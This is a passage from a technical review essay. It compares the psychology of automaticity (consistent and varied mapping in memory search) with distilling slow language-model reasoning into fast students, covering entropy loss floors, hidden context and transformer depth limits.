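Chow also complained that Schneider and Shiffrin never specified how much consistent practice automatic processing requires. Without a minimum, they could count a flat function after a few hundred trials as early automaticity, and a steep one as too little training. They sometimes called whatever happens under consistent mapping "automatic", which treats an experimental procedure as proof of a mental process. A category can explain some of the gain that researchers have credited to automaticity, especially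 early in practice, but it can't explain why old targets disrupt later searches.

### Familiarity that helps or misleads

Most experiments compare consistent with varied practice, which leaves open whether consistency helps, conflict harms, or both. Nosofsky, Cox and colleagues added a condition with no relevant history in *An Exemplar-Familiarity Model Predicts Short-Term and Long-Term Probe Recognition*. Their 2014 experiment had 150 students, 50 in each of three conditions. On each trial, a student saw a list of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pictures, about one per second, and then decided whether a test picture had been on the list. Each student did 125 trials in one session.

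| Condition | Source of the pictures | Time for a correct "new" answer, lists of two | Fitted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent mapping | 16 that appear on lists, 16 others that never do | 602 ms | 0.003 |
| All-new | fresh pictures on every trial | 724 ms | 0.056 |
| Varied mapping | 32 that can be on the list or not | 734 ms | 0.107 |

People were slower and less accurate with varied mapping than in the all-new condition at every list length, whether or not the picture had been on the list. Practice with pictures in conflicting roles had left them worse off than having no experience of the pictures. This is a problem for accounts in which gains and losses simply cancel, or in which people ignore conflicting episodes without any loss in performance, because under either account performance would be the same in both conditions. William Banks and Richard Atkinson had found the same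 order of response times in 1974 with short lists.

Nosofsky and colleagues explain the results by familiarity. A test picture activates the memory of every picture on the list, strongly if it matches and weakly if it doesn't. If $m_j$ is the memory strength of the picture that came $j$ places from the end of the list, and $s$ is the similarity between different pictures, a new test picture produces the total activation

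$$A = s\sum_j m_j + B$$

where $B$ is background activation from earlier lists and from life in general. A picture that was on the list contributes its full strength $m_j$ instead of $s\,m_j$. The person then collects evidence in small steps, each of which points to "old" with the probability

$$p = \frac{A}{A+k}$$

and otherwise to "new". The criterion $k$ is something that people learn to set so that old pictures usually lie above it and new ones below. When $p$ is close to a half, the steps go back and forth, and the decision is slow and error-prone.

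In the fitted model, after a list of eight, the pictures that do not match add about 1.9 units of misleading activation under varied mapping, 1.0 in the all-new condition and 0.05 under consistent mapping. A true match adds between two and three units. Under consistent mapping, a longer list therefore makes a new picture hardly any more familiar, and people did not take longer to reject one as the list grew.

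The model describes the effect of consistency better than it explains it. Nosofsky and colleagues fitted the similarity between pictures separately for each condition, rather than deriving it from a person's earlier trials. They suggest that people under varied mapping focus on when they saw a picture at the expense of what it shows, which makes different pictures harder to tell apart. They had also expected more background activation from earlier lists under varied mapping, but the fits did not show it. The model's ten adjustable parameters make it flexible, but it could not fit artificial data in which response times rose in a straight line.

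The all-new condition is also not quite a neutral baseline. Any picture a person recognizes in that condition must have been on the current list, so familiarity is a nearly perfect guide. Under varied mapping, each picture had been on about 24 lists by the end of the session, so familiarity was a poor guide to which pictures were on the current list. The harm may therefore come from having seen the pictures before, whether or not people had given conflicting responses to them.

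Familiarity may produce much of the advantage of consistent mapping. A picture from the list set appeared on about 48 lists during the session, while a picture from the other set appeared about four times, always as a test. A participant could do well by answering "old" to any picture that had appeared often, without learning a response to any particular picture. An experiment that showed both sets equally often could separate the effect of familiarity from that of learned responses.

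The advantage appeared quickly compared with the 1977 experiments, which took thousands of trials. Logan had suggested several reasons for such differences. Researchers who wait for a completely flat slope will wait longer than those who look for the first benefit, and letter displays may be hard to remember. Experiments with many stimuli also give people less practice on each one. But the students in the consistent condition had not got as far as the 1977 participants eventually did. They were still a little slower to recognize pictures from early in the list, so they were probably using their memory of the current list as well as what they had learned across trials.

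### Brain recordings during memory search

If people under consistent mapping can rely on long-term memory, they should do less work to keep the current list in mind. Cao, Busey and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Tracking the Development of Automaticity in Memory Search with Human Electrophysiology* by recording the brain's electrical activity. When a person holds a picture from one side of the screen in visual working memory, electrodes at the back of the head record different voltages on the left and right sides. In earlier experiments, this difference grew with the number of items people held, and it shrank when they searched for the same target on seven trials in a row.

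Cao and colleagues showed people lists of two or four pictures and then a test picture, in blocks of 100 trials. Thirteen people provided usable recordings. Under varied mapping, people made more errors and responded more slowly when the list was longer, but under consistent mapping, list length made no difference. The recorded electrical signal was also smaller under consistent mapping. Cao and colleagues conclude that under consistent mapping, people had learned to link each picture with its response. Under varied mapping, a picture would be linked to about as many "old" responses as "new" ones, so people would have to rely only on the current list.

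Unexpectedly, the signal did not grow as more pictures of a list appeared, even though people performed worse with longer lists. Cao and colleagues suggest that people actively held only the latest picture in mind. If so, the signal would measure the effort of holding something in mind rather than how much of the list a person remembered. The experimenters also told participants about the two kinds of mapping after the practice blocks. Some participants may then have chosen not to memorize the lists in the consistent blocks, which would reduce the signal even if processing had not become automatic.

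Learned responses could also help people hold items in mind. In *Working memory is supported by learning to represent items as actions*, Cochrane and Green (2023) had 151 people remember sequences of rotated shapes and reproduce them with six unmarked keys. In one condition each shape kept its key, and in another the computer reassigned the keys on every trial. People can remember a shape as a planned movement only if its key stays the same, and Cochrane and Green regard remembering items this way as a normal part of working memory. Consistency may therefore change the form in which people remember an item as well as reduce how much they have to remember.

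### Shared and separate representations in neural networks

Research on neural networks suggests why two tasks might be hard to combine at first and easy to combine later. In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) trained deep networks on four tasks for a simulated drone. The drone receives a GPS position and a camera image, and can report either a location or a type of object. Each task pairs one input with one output. The researchers varied how many internal units the tasks shared.

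Sharing internal units between tasks makes learning faster, because what the network learns about images in one task also helps with the other. But suppose the network has to report a location from the GPS position and an object from the image at the same time. If both GPS tasks use the same internal units, the GPS information also flows to the object output, where it interferes with the information from the image. With separate units for each task, the network can do both at once. In the experiment, networks with more overlap learned faster but made more errors when doing two tasks at once. Even networks with no designed overlap made some errors.

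The kind of training also mattered. When Ravi and colleagues started with highly shared units and trained a network on one task at a time, the network kept much of the sharing. The more they trained it on two tasks at once, the more it separated the tasks and the more slowly it learned. Unlike a person, a network can also be copied, and they note that developers can avoid interference by running several copies, though this takes more memory and computation.

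Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, worked out when separation is worth the slower learning. Suppose every trial calls for two tasks worth one point each, and that doing them one after the other costs $C$ points. Let $r$ be the number of successes that separate representations would bring over the whole period, divided by the number that shared ones would bring. Because separate representations take longer to learn, $r$ is below one. The two strategies earn the same when

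$$2 - C = 2r, \quad\text{so}\quad C = 2(1-r)$$

If separate representations would produce 80% as many successes, they are better only when the delay loses more than 0.4 points. Longer practice raises $r$ because the slow start matters less. Sagiv and colleagues suggest that this trade-off could help explain why people usually move from controlled to automatic processing as they learn a skill. However, they assume the learning curves rather than deriving them from a learning mechanism.

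This account is about combining tasks and does not by itself explain why the mapping has to be consistent, but it could be extended to do so. A letter that always calls for the same response can have its own route to it, whereas a letter whose response depends on the memory set must first be compared with the set, as must every other letter. People would then keep using this shared route however long they practiced with varied mapping. This remains a conjecture because no network in these experiments did a varied-mapping search.

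### Observations that would separate the accounts

The explanations can be true together, and some researchers combine them. Logan accepts an attention response in visual search, and Nosofsky and colleagues propose a version of their model that mixes familiarity with long-term categories. In their pure forms, however, three of them make different predictions:

| Observation | Attention strengthening | Stored episodes | Learning a category |
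|---|---|---|---|
| Targets and distractors swap roles | worse than before training | about as before training | little loss |
| New members of a trained category | benefit only if the whole category attracts attention | little benefit | nearly full benefit |
| Second task that occupies memory retrieval | less interference after practice | possibly more interference | no clear prediction |

The swap favors the attention account, at least for visual search. Results for new members of a category are mixed. In alphabet arithmetic, practice gave people almost no advantage on new letters, as instance theory predicts. But Logan mentions a 1984 experiment in which Schneider and Fisk found that 60 to 90% of a skill carried over to new words from the trained categories. People also learned equally fast with four and with eight words per category, although with eight they had fewer episodes with each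 word.

Logan answers that someone who decides whether a trout is a fish may store the trial as another encounter with "fish". This would save the theory only if there were independent evidence of how people interpret a stimulus, like the evidence Kovacs and Ashby gathered with their striped discs. They found transfer to some of the new discs, which fits the idea that each stored episode records only the feature the person attended to.

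This observation may be the most important of the three for the comparison with distillation. A person who has only stored answers has to return to the algorithm for each new problem. A student model is useful mainly if it can answer questions outside its training data, so it needs something more like the learned category or the attended feature.

Instance theory's most distinctive prediction is that some second tasks should interfere more as people practice. Psychologists usually choose a second task that disrupts the beginner's algorithm, and find that the interference fades with practice. Logan points out that a task that disrupts retrieval should interfere more as people come to rely on memory. If practice only reduced the need for attention, people should cope better with any second task.

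The network account makes its own prediction about the effects of practising a task alone. Two groups could do the same number of consistent trials, one with the task alone and the other with a second task alongside it. If separate representations develop only when people have to do both tasks at once, the first group should become fast but remain poor at combining them. Dual-task results from Schneider and Fisk partly support this. Schneider and Fisk attributed most of the later improvement to people learning to combine the two searches.

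## What a consistent mapping is when slow reasoning trains a fast model

People improve little with practice under varied mapping, even though the memory set determines the right response on every trial. Each theory of automaticity attributes this to how people learn. For a network trained by distillation, part of the explanation is mathematical, because training minimizes a known quantity. Applying the 1977 distinction to distillation rests on argument rather than experiment.

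Here $x$ is what the student receives, $c$ is anything else the teacher used, and $y$ is the answer. This $x$ is narrower than the one used for human tasks, which stood for everything a person has to go on. In a distilled version of the 1977 search, $x$ might be the display, $c$ the memory set and $y$ "target present". In iterated amplification, $x$ is the question, and $c$ includes the subquestions, the subanswers and whatever H knows or looks up.

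The mapping is consistent for a student if $x$ alone determines $y$, so that a question has the same answer whatever $c$ was. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ measures inconsistency as the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, that remains once the input is known. It is zero for a perfectly consistent mapping and one bit when two answers are equally likely.

This definition avoids the circularity that arises when researchers infer from what became automatic which descriptions people can use. The developer chooses the student's input before training starts, so anyone can check whether that input determines the answer.

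### The loss that training cannot remove

Cross-entropy training penalizes the student by $-\log_2 q(y \mid x)$, where $q$ is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's answer. The average penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q(Y \mid X)] = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid X)\big)\big]$$

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from $p(y \mid x)$, the actual frequencies of the teacher's answers to each question. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Training therefore pushes the student towards $p(y \mid x)$, and the loss can't fall below $H(Y \mid X)$. Since the student does not receive $c$, its target is an average over all the contexts that could lie behind the question:

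$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, c)$$

If the developer adds $c$ to the input, the floor drops to

$$H(Y \mid X, C) = H(Y \mid X) - I(Y; C \mid X)$$

where $I(Y; C \mid X)$, the conditional mutual information, is the number of bits that $c$ adds about the answer when $x$ is already known.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) and *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) prove versions of this result for self-distillation in which only the teacher receives extra information. Because the teacher supplies its full probabilities instead of a single answer, its own uncertainty no longer adds to the floor, which is exactly the mutual information. Hossain and colleagues also prove that the averaged distribution is at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average, so the student can end up less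 sure of its answers than the teacher.

The floor applies to loss on new examples. If a training set contains each question only once, every question in it has exactly one answer, and a large enough network can memorize all the answers. Its training loss could then approach zero even though the mapping is inconsistent.

### A letter that is a target half the time

Suppose that D is a target on half of its appearances and a distractor on the other half, and that the student has to say which. A student that does not receive the memory set and gives "target" the probability $q$ has an average loss of

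$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 q - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it equals 1 bit. A student that was 90% sure of "target" would do worse, at 1.74 bits, because its loss on each "distractor" answer would be 3.3 bits. The student is also wrong half the time whichever answer it picks, however long it trains. Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, give the general rule that on a question $x$, a student that receives only $x$ errs with probability at least $1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$.

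Now the developer adds the memory set to the input. D is a target when the set is M J D G and a distractor when it is C J K H. The uncertainty about D's label falls from 1 bit to 0, and the student can learn a single rule for every letter, "target if the letter is in the memory set".

### Varied mapping with the memory set in the input

Varied mapping therefore doesn't necessarily prevent distillation, even though it prevents automaticity in people. People also have the memory set, so their difficulty must come from how they learn or process the task. The derivation can't rule out a similar limit in networks, but experiments in which labels keep changing suggest that networks can overcome it.

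*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) used a test that resembles varied mapping. A network receives eight labeled images, four from each of two classes, and must then label a ninth. The labels swap at random between sequences, so the network has to use the examples to determine which label currently goes with which class.

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences of this kind from the start. No class of image had a fixed label, just as no letter has a fixed role under varied mapping. Some designs learned the task sooner than others, but all four were close to 100% correct by a million training steps.

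When Kapl and colleagues gave each class a permanent label instead, the networks first learned to use the examples in the sequence. They then came to rely more on associations stored in their weights and became worse at handling reassigned labels. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants similarly stopped rehearsing the memory set once consistent practice had made it unnecessary. But varied practice leaves people's search slow, whereas it gave these networks a different fast skill, reading a mapping from the input and applying it.

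*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters learn labels from examples in the prompt. Each prompt listed up to twelve sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints. About twenty attention heads (the parts of a network that carry information from one position in the text to another) attach the class of each sentence to its label. When a new sentence arrives, about ninety later heads compare its class with all the stored classes at once and copy the labels that match. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, the model's answer switched too, with no change to its weights.

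A person in a varied-mapping search makes such comparisons one after another, whereas the network makes them in parallel while computing a single token. But sorting sentences into two classes is easier than finding one of four letters in a crowded display, so the result does not show how well a network would perform under a heavy load.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, suggest why such a network need not form fixed habits. Errors drive changes to the weights, so a network that can already work out the answer from its input makes few errors and stores little about the particular items. They tested this with figures that varied on two features and belonged to one of two categories. When one feature determined the category and the examples came in an order familiar from training, the network solved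 new tasks almost perfectly from the examples, and its weights changed little. When the category depended on both features, it made more errors and had to learn by changing its weights.

### Entropy and the human gradient

If people learned in proportion to how predictable an item's role is, entropy should predict which letters they learned to detect in Schneider and Fisk's 1982 experiment. It does not:

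| Target to distractor trials | Entropy of the role, counting trials | Entropy of the role, counting appearances | Improvement with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | greatest |
| 10:5 | 0.92 bits | 0.60 bits | nearly as great |
| 10:10 | 1.00 bits | 0.40 bits | intermediate |
| 10:20 | 0.92 bits | 0.25 bits | little or none |
| 9:61 | 0.55 bits | 0.10 bits | little or none |

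The 10:5 and 10:20 letters have the same entropy if we count trials, but people clearly improved only on the 10:5 letters. If we count appearances, the order of the inconsistent letters is the reverse of what we would expect, because people improved least on the most predictable ones.

Entropy is symmetric, so a letter that is a distractor two thirds of the time is as predictable as one that is a target two thirds of the time. But the direction matters for a person learning to detect targets, because habitually attending to the 10:5 letter usually helps, while habitually attending to the 10:20 letter usually hurts.

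The entropies in the table are also calculated for someone who doesn't know the current target. The participants did know it, so for them every letter's role had an entropy of zero. The human gradient must therefore come from the way people learn, and developers can't use the 1982 ratios to predict how many exceptions a distilled model will tolerate.

### Context that the student never receives

Self-distillation with extra information is also called *context distillation*. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes the training as driven by the difference in what the teacher and student see and predict. With hidden context, the answers vary for a reason the student cannot see. How much harm this does depends on how $c$ varies.

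If $c$ is the same for every question, the student loses nothing by not receiving it. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) describes how developers have trained models to behave as if a fixed constitution or persona were always in the prompt. The student also loses nothing if $c$ follows from $x$, as when H breaks a question into subquestions by a fixed method and answers them from the question alone. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) similarly calls hidden information safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it perceives. The student lacks information it needs when $c$ varies independently of $x$ and changes the answer. If H looks up today's train fares and the question does not mention them, the student can only learn an average over past fares.

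In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, training continued anyway, with a reference solution as the hidden context. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then fell. Throughout the 100 steps, the student referred more and more often to a "reference solution" that was not in its input. The divergence between student and teacher dropped briefly and then stayed near its starting level. When a separate, larger teacher received the same input as the student, the divergence fell steadily.

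Their explanation is that each update pushes the student towards the particular reference solution that the teacher had. These pushes cancel out on average, but training applies them one at a time, and the student begins to store which reference goes with which question. *DAPD* (2026) tested whether unequal information was the cause. It kept the teacher the same but compared it with a student that also received a full solution attempt. The student's unsupported confidence decreased and its performance did not drop.

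But missing information may not explain the whole problem. The final answer to a mathematics problem follows from the problem itself, so a reference solution can also help by reducing the work the model has to do. Hossain and colleagues cut off a model's attempts partway and had the model continue them with and without the reference. On attempts that had originally failed, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached the right answer 77% of the time with the reference and 37% without it. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the figures were 67% and 50%. The larger model recovered more often without the reference, although the problems gave it no more information than they gave the smaller one. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the reference made almost no difference to either model.

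A student can also end up further behind its teacher than necessary. *PAST* (2026) constructs a task in which the student writes a string of $T$ binary digits and succeeds if they are all the same. At first it chooses each digit at random, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or about 0.2% for ten digits. The teacher knows the last digit of the student's attempt and repeats it at every position, so it always succeeds. But the digits the student has written so far don't reveal the last one. Averaged over the two possibilities, the teacher's advice at each position is an even split between 0 and 1, which is what the student does already, so training changes nothing.

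In this example, the method of distillation matters as much as the hidden digit. The training is on-policy. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) contrasts this with off-policy distillation, in which the teacher writes the training text. If the teacher wrote the strings here, half would be all zeros and half all ones. A student could learn from them to choose the first digit at random and then repeat it, and it would always succeed, even though the first digit would still carry one bit of uncertainty.

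The most direct way to fix hidden context is to put it in the input or let the model look it up. Singh and colleagues prove that a system that looks up the missing information beats every student without it, provided that the system's rate of failing to extract the right query is lower than the best such student's error rate. They assume that the source returns the right facts and that the rest of the procedure is sound.

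### Noisy teachers and unsettled questions

Some variation remains even if the student receives everything the teacher had. One cause is a noisy teacher, which gives different answers to the same question with the same information, for example because it samples its reasoning at random and sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose a teacher answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. The entropy of its answers is 0.72 bits, which is the lowest average loss a student can reach, and the student reaches it by giving the right answer a probability of 80%. If the developer always takes the student's most probable answer, the student is right every time. Noise therefore keeps the loss above zero without necessarily causing errors, and a student can be more accurate than a single run of its teacher.

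This requires the right answer to be the most common one and the student to have enough examples, or similar enough questions, to identify it. Distinguishing a majority from an even split takes dozens of times as many examples when the majority is 55% as when it is 80%. But the derivation contains no fixed limit on false feedback like the one in the concept-learning experiments.

Other questions have no settled answer. In the transit example, two competent planners may have the same figures and still disagree because one prioritizes cost and the other service. If the training data contain both views equally often, a student that gives each design a probability of one half has learned the data correctly. Taking the more probable answer would present one planner's priorities as a fact about the designs rather than correct an error.

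Developers can resolve part of such a disagreement by adding context to the input. If they specify that the city puts cost first, the planners may well agree, which would make the varied mapping consistent. Some disagreement may remain because people cannot state all their priorities or have not decided on them.

An even split between two answers has an entropy of one bit whatever the cause, so a developer has to find the cause another way. Running the teacher several times with the same $x$ and $c$ shows how much its answers vary when the context is fixed. Keeping $x$ the same and changing $c$ shows how much the answers depend on the context. Separating slips from real disagreement is harder, but people usually accept a correction when someone points out a slip, whereas planners with different priorities may still disagree after checking each other's work.

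### Consistent answers that are wrong or rare

A teacher can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a teacher holds that every year divisible by four is a leap year. Its answers depend only on the year, so $H(Y \mid X)$ is zero and a student can copy them perfectly, including the wrong answer for 1900. The loss does not reveal the error, because it compares the student's answers with the teacher's rather than with the correct ones. Discarding questions on which the teacher's answers disagree would not remove the error either. A student of the noisy teacher above can make fewer mistakes, even though that teacher is less consistent.

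Consistency also differs from frequency. The training loss is an average over questions, so each type of question counts in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose a type of yes-or-no question makes up one in 10,000 examples and always has a determinate answer. A student that guesses at even odds on it adds only 0.0001 bits to the average loss, so training does little to correct this, although more examples of that type would help. If another type makes up a tenth of the examples and its answers split evenly for hidden reasons, it adds 0.1 bits that no amount of practice can remove.

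However, how rare a question is depends on what the student learns. A student that stores a separate response for each combination of letter and memory set needs to see each combination, but one that learns the membership rule can answer for a memory set it has never seen.

### Answers that take too many steps

Even a consistent, correct and common answer may take more computation than a fast policy can do. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, so the mapping from the product to the smaller prime has zero entropy. A developer can produce as many correct training pairs as desired by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a student model is still unlikely to factor a large product in a single pass.

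*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure that captures this difference. Conditional *time-bounded entropy*, $H_T(Y \mid X)$, is the uncertainty that remains for the best model that runs within a time limit $T$, where "best" also accounts for program length. It can't be lower than $H(Y \mid X)$, and it can be far higher. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of digits. The string contains no more information than the seed, but if such generators are secure, a program with limited time and no access to the seed can barely predict the digits better than chance. For a fast student, a low $H(Y \mid X)$ is therefore necessary for low loss but not sufficient. Singh and colleagues list computation as a component of $H(Y \mid X)$, but a deterministic calculation adds no ordinary entropy, so computation fits the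 time-bounded measure better.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are particularly constrained in how many steps they can compute in sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey results that place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, a class of functions that circuits of moderate size can compute with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Transformers can exceed this limit by writing intermediate tokens and reading them back.

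*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) gives a simple example. The input describes two separate chains of equal length and names one link, and the answer is the last link of the same chain. Each input has exactly one right answer, which anyone can find by following the chain link by link. But if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for chains of every length without a chain of thought.

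Such proofs concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't show where a particular model fails. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate a limit for actual models by counting the elementary operations in the longest sequence between one written token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the limit is 4,490 operations with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion. Text length accounts for only 340 of the 11,662, so a longer prompt hardly increases the depth. These are upper bounds, and many of the operations are parts of large sums, so a model can do far fewer useful steps of reasoning in one pass.

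Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that a giant lookup table can replace any deep computation with a shallow one, which is why their definition limits the size of the circuit. A student model can use the same shortcut on a small scale by memorizing answers to questions that recur, as Logan's participants did with alphabet arithmetic. It would then not be as fast on new questions.

The permutation task from 2018 shows how depth can limit a student even when every answer is consistent. A network can in principle combine the 63 moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and reach the answer in a few rounds. Each doubling of the moves adds another round, so a student with a fixed number of layers will eventually run out of them unless it finds a shortcut or writes down intermediate results.

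## Which kinds of reasoning have been distilled and which have not

A fast student can fail because its input does not determine the answer, or because the answer takes more steps than one pass allows. Since 2024, researchers have tried to distill many kinds of slow reasoning into fast policies, and the failed attempts help distinguish these two causes. Some failures have neither cause, since a network may have enough layers to compute an answer and still not learn to do so from the answers alone.

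### Training on answers that agree

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Meta's 2023 language model Llama-2-70B-chat answer a set of questions by a slow method that produced intermediate text and often took several prompts. They then trained the model to give those final answers directly, without the intermediate text. They compare the result to a driver who no longer has to plan a familiar route, but they do not discuss consistent and varied mapping.

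They trained without an answer key, so they filtered the slow method's answers by agreement. For most tasks, they ran the slow method several times on each question, kept the majority answer, and dropped questions that had no majority. When the model had to choose the better of two responses, they ran it with the responses in both orders and dropped the pair if the winner changed. This is a rough test of consistency, since it favors questions to which the slow method keeps giving the same answer.

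The results differ greatly between tasks:

| Task | Direct answers | Slow method | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a biased opinion in the question | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging two responses (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

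In the last-letter task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so the right answer for "Edgar Bob" is "rb". The slow method had the model rephrase the question before answering it. After training on only 200 examples, the student was more than twice as accurate as its teacher. Voting over eight answers could explain this gain. If the teacher is right 45% of the time and its mistakes are all different, the right answer gets three or four votes and each wrong answer gets one. Even without the voting filter, the student reached 87.5%, as expected if the teacher's errors were mostly random deviations from a simple rule.

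But slow reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues also filtered the model's direct answers in the same way and trained on those, which raised accuracy from 30% to 69.5%. More than half of the total improvement therefore did not require rephrasing. The task suits a fast policy because the rule never changes and a network can pick out all the last letters at once.

The coin-flip questions describe a coin that starts heads up and a series of people who do or don't flip it. The student only matched its teacher on these questions. If the teacher's errors had been independent from one run to the next, a majority vote over eight runs would have been right about 98% of the time, and the student would have had nearly perfect training data. The student's score suggests that the teacher instead repeated its mistakes on the same questions, and voting can't remove repeated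 mistakes.

Some of those mistakes probably came from the wording, because flipping a coin usually means tossing it, which leaves the result unknown. Adding "Flip means reverse" and asking for a yes or no raised the model's direct accuracy from 56% to 67%. More practice or more layers would not have resolved this ambiguity. The student may also still have done a little of its reasoning in writing, since its answers averaged 50 tokens.

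For the trivia questions, the slow method first rewrote the question without the opinion and then answered it. As long as the rewriting worked, the teacher's answer did not depend on the opinion, so the student could learn to ignore opinions altogether, much as people learn to ignore a letter that is always a distractor. Accuracy on questions without an opinion did not fall (78.6%, against 73.8% for direct answers), although there were only 50 of these questions.

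Judging responses is the closest of the five tasks to amplification. In the slow method, Branch-Solve-Merge, the model lists criteria for a good response, rates the responses on each criterion separately, and averages the ratings. This took about 2,100 tokens per judgment, compared with four for the student. The student agreed with human experts more often than its teacher. On MT-bench, a second set of conversations unlike the training data, agreement was 72% for the student and 65% for the teacher. The student's verdict changed with the order of the responses in 12% of cases, compared with 30% for the teacher and 57% for direct answers.

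People disagree about which response is better, so this task is not perfectly regular. But the order of the responses should not matter, and the filter removed the cases in which it had determined the verdict. The ratings also don't depend on one another, so a network could in principle compute them in parallel.

Distilling grade-school mathematics went badly. Yu and colleagues took 7,461 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of word problems, and paired each with the majority answer from ten chains of thought. The student trained on these pairs did no better than the untrained model. Taking the majority of ten attempts didn't help the student either (7.4%), though it raised chain-of-thought reasoning to 59%.

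Irregularity in the problems cannot explain this, because each problem determines its answer. Noise in the training data is not enough to explain it either. Only 57% of the majority answers were correct, but a student that had learned to reproduce its training answers on new problems, errors included, would still have scored around 57%. Word problems also take several steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Later work with the same kind of problem suggests that this depth is only part of the explanation.

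### Removing the steps gradually

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) remove the written reasoning steps gradually during training. To multiply 12 by 34, a model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408. Once it can do this, training continues without the first token of the working, then without the first two, until the model goes straight from the question to 408. Each removal changes the task suddenly, so they reset part of the training algorithm each time. They also occasionally remove a few tokens ahead of schedule, which prepares the model for the next stage.

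The table compares this method with training on full working and with training on answers alone:

| Task | Model | Full working | Answers only | Gradual removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 9 × 9 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100% | 0% | 99% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GSM8K | Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% |
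| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

The multiplication results are the clearest evidence in this area. Products are perfectly consistent, and there were 808,000 training examples for each size of number. The successful and unsuccessful students had the same number of layers and the same final task. So neither irregularity nor depth can explain why training on answers alone failed at nine digits. The network was able to compute the product in one pass, but it did not learn how from the answers alone. The student trained with written steps did learn how, and could then do without them. At nine digits, it answered 11 times as fast as a model that wrote out its working.

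Shiffrin and Schneider's participants likewise needed to rehearse the memory set before they could do without it.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a theoretical account for a simpler problem, parity, which asks whether a selected group of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. (The coin-flip task is a parity problem in words.) Combining eight digits one at a time takes seven steps, but combining them in pairs, and then combining the results in pairs, takes three rounds. The paper's training schedule removes the written steps in batches that follow these rounds, and the network learns to carry out those steps internally. Blank positions replace the removed steps and give the network extra room to work in parallel. A long chain whose steps can be regrouped can therefore become a shallow computation, and the network can learn the regrouping from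 the training schedule.

With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could not internalize all of the working. When it had internalized part of the working, its accuracy stayed above 70% at four times the normal speed, but accuracy fell to zero when no working was left. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which could mean too few layers or too few parameters. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

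Mistral reached 38% on GSM8K when trained on answers alone. In Yu and colleagues' 2024 work at Meta, a model ten times larger got 7%, but Mistral had 378,000 training examples, about fifty times as many. A small, noisy training set and an older model probably account for much of the failure at Meta. Mistral's result shows that the failure was not due to a fixed limit on what a network can do in one pass.

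Mistral still scores 17 points lower without written steps than with them. Its number of layers may explain the gap, but the results for Phi-3 give reason to doubt it. Phi-3 is more than thirty times the size of GPT-2 Small and solved far more problems with written steps, yet the two models scored almost the same without them. If the number of layers were all that mattered, Phi-3 should have done better, so some of the problem must lie in the training.

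### Problems unlike those in training

A student may also learn shortcuts that work only for the problems it practised. In *Masked Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati study this concern by training a student with 0.5 billion parameters to give the solutions of a teacher with 4 billion. During training, the student sees 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the teacher's reasoning. They also vary whether the teacher or the student writes the training text. The tasks are GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

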